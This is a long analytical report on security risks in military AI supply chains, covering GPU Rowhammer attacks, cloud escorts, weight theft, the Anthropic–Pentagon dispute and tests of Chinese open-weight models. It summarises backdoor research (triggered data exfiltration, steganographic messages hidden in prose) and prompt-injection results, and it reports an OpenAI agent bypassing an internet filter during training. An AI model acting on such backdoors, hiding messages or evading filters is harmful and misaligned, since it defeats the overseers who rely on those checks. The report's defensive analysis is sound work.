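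Proving that a chip was not sabotaged at the factory is harder than sabotaging it. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with one tiny added component. A program could charge this component by repeating an unlikely sequence of instructions, and the processor then gave the program full control. Ordinary tests would not have included that sequence. An inspector can look for extra circuits by stripping a chip layer by layer, but this destroys the chip and reveals little about other chips. Still, a saboteur would have to plan years ahead without knowing which chips an enemy would buy, which is much harder than stealing an administrator's password.

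Firmware is the software built into a device, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. Malware in firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. In 2018 the security company ESET found that Sednit, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, had put such malware on an ordinary computer. AI chips also have firmware, as well as drivers that connect them to the operating system. Manufacturers sign firmware so that a device can reject altered versions, but this doesn't help if an attacker has the signing key or the signed version has a bug. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which bugs in programs written for Nvidia's GPUs let an attacker tamper with a model.

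### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program repeatedly opens one row, cells in nearby rows leak charge, and a bit may flip between 0 and 1. Researchers have known for more than a decade that this attack, called Rowhammer, works on ordinary computer memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to make it work on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000.

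The card's memory restores every charge about once every 23 milliseconds, so the attacker has to open a row at least 12,300 times within that period. The memory also tracks heavily used rows and restores their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows in each section, or bank, so the researchers used more than 16. They searched four banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip.

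One bit can be enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, as

±2^(*e*−15) × (1 + *m*/1024),

where five of the bits give *e* and ten give *m*. Most weights are well below 1, so the highest bit of *e*, which is worth 16, is 0. Changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and 0.01 becomes about 655. With this change, an image classifier called ResNet50 fell from 80% accuracy to less than 0.1%. The researchers moved the victim's data around in memory until the flip landed on a sensitive weight, and eight attempts were usually enough. Of the four flips they tried in this way, two landed in *m* and did almost no harm.

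An operator would quickly notice a model that gets everything wrong, but a backdoor would be much harder to notice. Lin and colleagues also cite studies in which carefully chosen bit flips planted one. Their own attack required the attacker and victim to take turns on the same card with error correction switched off. It produced no flips on the two other cards they tried, one of them an A100, which is made for data centres. Giving each customer a whole card, or a separate part of a card's memory, prevents this kind of tampering between customers.

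Nvidia recommended the simplest fix, switching on error correction, which slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10%. In 2026 the same University of Toronto laboratory bypassed it with a new attack that flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the first attack. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three can cause it to change the block incorrectly without reporting an error.

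With error correction on, the new attack caused a double error about once an hour. Each double error disables the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. An attacker who repeated the attack after every reset could keep the card out of use for up to a quarter of the time. The researchers also used the errors to take full control of the host computer. They needed four days to find suitable bits and less than two minutes for the final step.

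The 2026 attack failed on the newer cards the group tested and on those with high-bandwidth memory, which large data centres use for leading models. An army is more likely to have vulnerable cards in workstations and small servers. These would be at risk even if the army did not share them with outsiders, because a malicious library running with an ordinary user's permissions could carry out the attack. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Neither attack has been publicly reported outside a laboratory.

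### Engineers in China and their American escorts

Attackers have stolen government data from commercial clouds without touching the hardware. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of senior US officials and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. People who maintain a cloud may be able to reach the data on it without breaking in.

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft employed many of its engineers abroad, so it met this requirement with "digital escorts", as the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica revealed in July 2025. An engineer in China would take on a maintenance job and join an online call with an escort, an American with a security clearance. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's cloud.

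Microsoft used engineers in China for Pentagon systems for nearly ten years, an arrangement that covered data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. GenAI.mil, where ChatGPT also runs at Level 5, opened after Microsoft had ended the practice.

The escorts often could not judge the commands they entered. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of requests a month. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script labelled as a server repair did something malicious, though he thought the damage would be limited. Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, cited audit logs as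 a safeguard. These help investigators afterwards but may not stop a harmful command in time.

Indy Crowley, who negotiated the arrangement for Microsoft, had a stronger argument. He once asked a federal official whether only US citizens had written the code in another supplier's product, and the official could not be sure. Armed forces use a lot of software written by foreigners, but developers can review and test new code before release, while a command entered in a live system takes effect immediately.

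Microsoft stopped using the engineers in China within days of the report. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government, but ProPublica obtained Microsoft's 2025 security plan and found no mention of China or foreign engineers.

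New Pentagon rules in September barred the use of staff from adversarial countries. They also required escorts to be technically qualified in the system, and logs to identify the escort and the person escorted and to record every command. In December Congress put the ban into the annual defence act. According to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), it applies even when an American supervises the work. GovWin describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while ProPublica describes a ban on people based there. Only GovWin's version would cover a Chinese citizen working in Seattle. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that the Pentagon would not say whether its investigation had found anything.

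These measures close an obvious gap, but a rule on nationality would not stop an American administrator who takes a bribe. The requirements for qualified escorts and detailed logs are more useful against that threat. Cloud providers could also grant access only for the length of a repair and have a second engineer approve each risky command.

### China's complaint about the H20

China has similar worries about American chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely, according to TRT World. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips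 had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, CTV News reported.

The regulator did not name the experts or describe a test of the chip, and Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The summons is therefore evidence of distrust but not of a backdoor. Nvidia's denial doesn't rule out a backdoor, because buyers have no practical way to check it. The distrust continued after the summons, and when Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the H200, another Nvidia chip, analysts doubted that Beijing would let companies buy it.

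The regulator also cited the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking restricted chips to China. It would require a way to establish where exported chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

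*d* = 200*t*/2 = 100*t* km

away. A chip that should be in Malaysia but is really in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km from a server in Kuala Lumpur, cannot reply in under 25 milliseconds. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server. A slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when the Senate was considering adding it to the next defence act. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Later in November, under pressure over smuggling, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers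 outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports which chips they have and where. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

The bill would allow chips to be located but not switched off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences would openly have much of the power that China accused Nvidia of hiding. Allied armies that run American chips on isolated networks would need an exemption or their own licence server. The current bill would be easier for them because it also accepts site inspections and sworn statements.

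### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it. The owner may never find out, because the original file stays in place. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 19 minutes. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about 13 days, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing it.

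The thief can also study the model for weaknesses. The operator of a hosted model can log and limit the questions people send it, but a thief with the weights can try millions of inputs in private and calculate how each one affects the answer. SecurityWeek gives the example of a criminal who steals a bank's fraud-detection model to learn how to evade it.

The hypothetical army built its intelligence assistant from a public base model, so an enemy already has most of the assistant's abilities. The fine-tuned version is still worth stealing, because an enemy could test false reports on it until one made the assistant leave bridging equipment out of its summary, then let the army intercept that report. The weights might also reveal parts of the old intelligence reports used in fine-tuning. Changing passwords would not undo the theft, and a replacement trained from the same base on the same reports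 might have the same weaknesses.

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that works for the US government, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 the most capable states when the theft is one of their top priorities. The report identified 38 distinct methods of attack. A later RAND report applies the same approach to knowledge of how to train advanced models and lists 44 methods. This knowledge is harder to protect than a file of weights because it is spread among many people and documents.

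An armed force should plan for attackers at Level 5, since rival intelligence services have good reason to want its models. Developers don't publish which level they have reached, so a military customer would have to ask for evidence in the contract. The levels measure only protection against theft, so a supplier could reach the highest one and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

### What still enters an isolated network

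Armed forces keep some of their most secret work on networks with no connection to the internet. This prevents outsiders from logging in remotely or sharing a GPU, and stops malware from sending passwords to an outside address. It also makes model weights harder to steal, although 140 gigabytes of weights can fit on a memory card.

Even an isolated network runs on chips, firmware and usually a model that come from outside. A backdoor triggered by a date or a topic works just as well there. Updates and documents also have to enter the network, often on portable drives. In 2008 an infected flash drive at a US base in the Middle East spread malware into the American military's classified networks, as William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later.

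Isolation also delays fixes. Nvidia planned to publish a security notice about the 2026 memory attack on 25 August. A headquarters that brings in updates once a quarter might not have received any fix until late November.

If the hypothetical army moved its assistant from the commercial cloud to its own isolated servers, the cloud provider's administrators would lose their access. The army would need its own administrators, and the server manufacturer's technicians might visit to make repairs. US government guidelines on such visits call for escorts who are cleared and technically qualified. The army should also destroy failed disks instead of returning them under warranty, because they may still hold the weights and the intelligence reports.

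## Suppliers that can restrict, change or withdraw a model

An isolated network keeps outsiders away from a model, but the model's developer has already shaped how it behaves. The developer may also write the licence, run the machines and control the accounts, which would let it restrict or withdraw the model without breaking into any system.

### Means of control

Developers fine-tune most assistants to refuse certain requests by giving the model examples of such requests and rewarding it for declining. This changes the weights, so the model still refuses wherever it is installed, including on a classified network. It can also refuse requests that the developer never meant to block. In 2025 Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary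 Judgment* (2026) notes that the agency was using the commercial version instead of the one made for government, and that Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. The operator can change the filter without retraining the model, for example to block questions about a newly discovered software flaw. Filters can also record users' questions, which may themselves be sensitive.

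The operator of a hosted model can replace it with a new version overnight. The new version may be better on average but worse at a customer's particular task, or it may refuse requests the old one accepted. Suppliers often let customers stay on a named version for a while, but they eventually retire it.

Licence terms forbid some uses without making them impossible. A supplier that learns of a breach can sue, end the contract or close the customer's account. Closing the account immediately cuts off access to a hosted model, but not to weights the customer already holds. In that case, the supplier can still withhold support and later versions.

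| Means of control | Hosted model | Proprietary model on a government network | Open-weight model run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | Supplier can change them at any time | Fixed until the government installs a new version | Present in the downloaded file, but the user can change them by fine-tuning |
| Filters | Supplier runs them | Only those installed with the model | User chooses them |
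| Updates | Supplier decides | Supplier makes them, government decides whether to install them | User decides, but the developer may stop publishing new versions |
| Licence terms | Apply, and the supplier can often see breaches | Apply, but the supplier may not see breaches | May apply, but the developer can rarely check |
| Account access | Supplier can suspend it | Supplier has no switch, but a cloud provider may | None, unless the user rents the machines |
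| Support | Supplier can end it | Supplier can end it | Developer usually promises little |

The middle column describes how the Pentagon ran Claude. Under a different contract, the supplier's staff might operate the model, which would give the supplier more control.

The hypothetical army's intelligence assistant belongs in the right-hand column, because its base model is open-weight. The developer cannot take that model back. However, the contractor could refuse to deliver the next quarterly version, and the cloud provider could suspend the army's account. The army should therefore keep its own copies of the weights, the fine-tuning data and the software that runs the model.

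### The dispute over Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A later D.C. Circuit appeals ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes the ban on lethal autonomous warfare as covering a system that identifies a target, determines that it meets the criteria for an attack, and fires.

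The department did not object to the bans at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

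An Anthropic executive also questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, based on press reports in the court record. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to this use, but officials doubted whether they could depend on Claude.

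On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the terms on 26 February.

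The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth made formal determinations under two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in department work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

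Emil Michael wrote the department's risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic. In his assessment of 2 March, he called the company "hostile". On 4 March, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under section 4713. The judges weighed one company's "relatively contained" financial risk against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one.

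### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
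| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. A company that openly states and argues about its terms is not an adversary in that sense, and she found nothing in the record to explain why a contract dispute would lead Anthropic to sabotage. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Department rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment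 by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk reported that she left the department free to choose another supplier.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Earlier in the case, the Justice Department had described a much narrower designation. Its lawyers said section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

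In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority's definition as "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design to limit its function by training it to refuse some tasks. RedState reports that Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a mere risk, and accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions". The supplier's motive did not matter under this statute. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

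Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had passed the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Her concern has some basis, because nearly every developer trains its assistant to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition of "manipulate" would fit most of the Pentagon's other AI suppliers too. Their main protection would be the requirement that exclusion be necessary.

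On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open that month, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, contractors have to comply with the section 4713 order, even though Lin's injunction against the other designation is permanent. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for both direct and indirect uses of Claude.

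### What Anthropic can change after delivery

Michael warned in his assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March. Anthropic's head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied that the company only provides the model to the department or its main contractor, and that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read users' prompts once the model is running on the department's systems. Claude Gov has a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but the program cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

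The government produced no evidence against this account. Michael did not repeat the claim in his second declaration a week later, and the government stated in a later filing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Lin treated this as a concession that the risk was unfounded. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also reports that the government abandoned the claim.

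Lin's finding applies to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, not to commercial Claude, which has safeguards that can intervene during use. The finding also depends on unchallenged statements by Anthropic's staff, since no independent inspector examined the systems for the court.

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. In April, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain, the majority later found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. According to Lin, Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it must train a complete replacement. The department and its cloud providers test the replacement, and the department decides whether to install it.

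The two rulings also seem to conflict over whether Anthropic can enforce its bans on certain uses. Lin found that the bans in Claude Gov's usage policy were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both statements can be true if they refer to different times. Anthropic cannot stop a forbidden use of a model it has already delivered, but it could train the next version to refuse that use.

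Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a harmful change. Such tests would probably catch a model that refused a common task, but they offer much less protection against a backdoor planted by an insider. The government could therefore have made a stronger technical case than it did. However, the same weakness exists in every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. At the hearing in May, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", a description that applied equally to the models that were replacing it.

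### Whether an open restriction is a security risk

The government's best argument is that soldiers suffer the same loss whatever the supplier's motive. An air-defence system that stops because its model declines a task fails as badly as one sabotaged by an enemy. Katsas made this point when he wrote that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". A commander also may not be able to work out from the contract exactly which requests the model will refuse, because Anthropic trains Claude on broad principles, such as balancing helpfulness against harm, as well as on specific prohibitions.

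The best argument for Anthropic is that a buyer can plan for a restriction it knows about. The department knew of both bans, could test the model for refusals, and could use another model for the forbidden tasks, none of which is possible with a hidden backdoor. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was also partly a warning about quality, because Amodei said Claude could not yet do the job reliably. If a government punishes suppliers for stating such limits, suppliers have a reason not to disclose them, and the government will know less about its own weapons.

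A refusal at the wrong moment would clearly be dangerous, but a buyer can keep the model out of any system that cannot tolerate one. The department only had to stop buying Claude to do this with its own purchases, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Subcontractors give it a better reason to do more than that, because one of them could build Claude into a product that the department buys from another company. Government lawyers made this argument in court, but it does not appear in Michael's assessment, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules might deal with the subcontractor problem.

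Michael still defends the designation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's account of a CNBC interview on 20 November, quotes him as saying Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. That claim does not match the court record, in which only two restrictions remained in dispute. RedState says Anthropic had allowed weapons development.

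### Replacing Claude

The chief information officer's 180-day period ended on 1 September 2026, before all the classified work had moved to other models. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model used in cyber defence.

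These dates reflect technical difficulty, the war the department was fighting, and the two courts' disagreement over whether its orders could stand.

A programmer can often switch an application to another model by changing a few lines of code, but establishing that the new model does the job takes longer. Staff have to rewrite prompts, repeat any fine-tuning, reconnect tools and run all the tests again. If a headquarters has 40 applications that use one model, and each needs two weeks of work from one of four teams, the change takes 20 weeks. That leaves less than six weeks of a 180-day deadline for security approval, which can take much longer.

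Contractors faced a similar problem. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to re-engineer products and did not know what to do about finished work that Claude had helped to produce. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic and the associations had an interest in stressing the burden, but the question about finished work is difficult because removing a model from a contractor's network does not remove the code it has already written.

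### Suspensions for safety reasons

A supplier may also stop a model it no longer trusts. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company then announced a pause in other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and in "inference with tool-use".

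News organisations understood this as a pause in training, so it does not show that customers lost access to ChatGPT. But a working agent also relies on inference with tools, so if a supplier extended such a pause to its customers, an army's agents would stop filing reports or booking transport. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A headquarters that had planned to use the new model would have had to keep using an older one.

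Armed forces have good reason to want suppliers to pause a model when an agent escapes its limits in a test, because the agent could do more harm on a military network. They should therefore expect interruptions. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of a pause where possible and let the customer keep running an earlier version that the problem doesn't affect.

### Five suppliers instead of one

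The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Claude by signing agreements with eight companies. Whether this makes a military user safer depends on the kind of harm and on how much the suppliers have in common.

Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that at least one of five is compromised is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%,

and the chance that all five are compromised is

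0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 300 million.

For availability, the chance that all five suppliers fail matters more, because an army whose five models can replace one another loses its service only in that case. For confidentiality, the chance that at least one supplier is breached matters more if every supplier receives the same documents, because one breach exposes every document. If the army divides the documents equally among the suppliers, each breach exposes only a fifth of them, and the average loss is 2% of the documents, the same as with a single supplier.

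Extra models help protect integrity only if somebody compares their answers. If each army office uses a different model and never checks it against another, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one office is relying on a compromised model.

These calculations assume that one supplier's compromise does not make another's more likely. But all five may use the same component. Suppose an attack on it has a 0.5% chance of compromising all five suppliers at once, and each supplier's total risk remains 2%.

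| Arrangement | At least one compromised | All compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 2% | 2% |
| Two independent suppliers | 4% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Five independent suppliers | 9.6% | about 1 in 300 million |
| Five suppliers with a shared component | 7.8% | about 1 in 200 |

The shared component makes the loss of all five suppliers more than a million times as likely as it would be if they were independent. Two independent suppliers would protect better against a total loss than these five.

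Model suppliers use the same chips and sometimes the same sources of training data, and an army that switches between them through LiteLLM depends on that software library whichever model it uses. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes without any attack, as Churilov found with invented package names. If an allied army buys only from American companies, a single decision by the US government could cut it off from all of its suppliers.

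A backup also needs spare capacity. If five suppliers share the work equally and each runs at 85% of its capacity, suddenly losing one would raise the load on the other four to about 106%, which could slow every service.

The hypothetical army could manage with two models from different developers, one rented and one open-weight on its own servers. It should give each model only the documents it needs and connect them through separate software. It should switch between them during exercises several times a year, so that staff find out which applications fail before they need the backup.

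## Models from rival states

An army that wants a model no supplier can withdraw needs open weights, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

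Governments have three main worries about models from rival states: the developer may collect users' data, the model may be too easy to misuse or manipulate through prompt injection, or the developer may have hidden something in the weights. People often confuse these worries in public debate, although each requires different evidence and a different remedy.

### What running the model locally prevents

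Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app sends their questions to the company, which stores data in China, according to its privacy policy. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so Beijing would not need a backdoor to read the questions.

An army can avoid this by downloading the weights and running them on its own isolated servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that such a model cannot "phone home" even if its weights contain malicious behaviour. A backdoor can leak a secret only if the model has access to the secret, the trigger appears, the surrounding software lets the model act, the message has a route out, and somebody is there to receive it.

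An agent with web access may meet all of them. The same paper describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models to steal data when a conversation turned to certain subjects. The agent looked up what it had stored about the user, encoded it and put it in an ordinary-looking web request. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time. One of the models was Chinese, one French and one American, so an attacker can add this behaviour after a model is released, regardless of who made it.

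Even a model without web access could hide information in its answers. In another experiment, TrojanStego, models concealed 32-bit secrets in normal prose, and a receiver who knew the code recovered 87% of them. Thirty-two bits are enough to encode a position to within 10 metres anywhere in a square 650 km across. The enemy would still need to get the text, which is possible if a headquarters shares its summaries widely.

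Local hosting doesn't cure weak resistance to prompt injection, political bias, or a backdoor that produces wrong answers.

### Tests of DeepSeek and later Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

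The hijacking test used prompt injection. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives the results by task:

| What the attacker wanted | DeepSeek R1-0528 | gpt-oss | Average for GPT-5 and Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal login credentials | 37% | 27% | 4% |
| Send phishing emails | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| Download or run malware | 49% | 28% | 4% |

The first column (DeepSeek) averages about 45% and the last (closed American models) about 4%, which gives the twelvefold difference. But gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, averages 34%, more than nine times the average for the closed American models, so most of the gap also appears between open-weight and closed American models. An army that replaced DeepSeek with gpt-oss would have reduced this risk by only about a quarter. The percentages count attempts, including those that the agent's tools blocked.

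CAISI's announcement also quoted the commerce secretary saying "American AI dominates", so the agency was not a disinterested judge, but its later results are less one-sided. In its July 2026 tests, it tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and chose the most effective for each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When automated software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The American models had their suppliers' filters switched on, while the open-weight models had no added filters, so the tests fairly compare what customers receive but don't isolate the quality of the weights.

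CAISI also helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. The participants succeeded at least once against every model.

Other official tests of Chinese models have measured their capabilities. In May, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation covered capability and cost but not resistance to hijacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. This result is useful to an army whose enemies can download Kimi, but it doesn't show whether the army could safely install Kimi itself.

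A former State Department official writes in Just Security that American testing has been "slow and sporadic". He recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results then languished inside the government.

### Political bias

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and this has a clear effect on the models. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as claims about the mass detention of Uyghurs. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving critical claims.

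The bias can depend on the language. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An intelligence unit that tested it only in English could misjudge how it handles intercepted Chinese documents.

Copies of the same model can behave differently, so an evaluation of one may not apply to another. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions on China-sensitive subjects. The released version of DeepSeek-R1 answered significantly differently from the other models, but the version hosted by Amazon Web Services did not.

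Researchers have also found signs of the bias inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a general method for comparing two models' activations. The method identified a feature linked to Chinese government positions in DeepSeek and Qwen models. Such a method should detect a bias that affects many answers more easily than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

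### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

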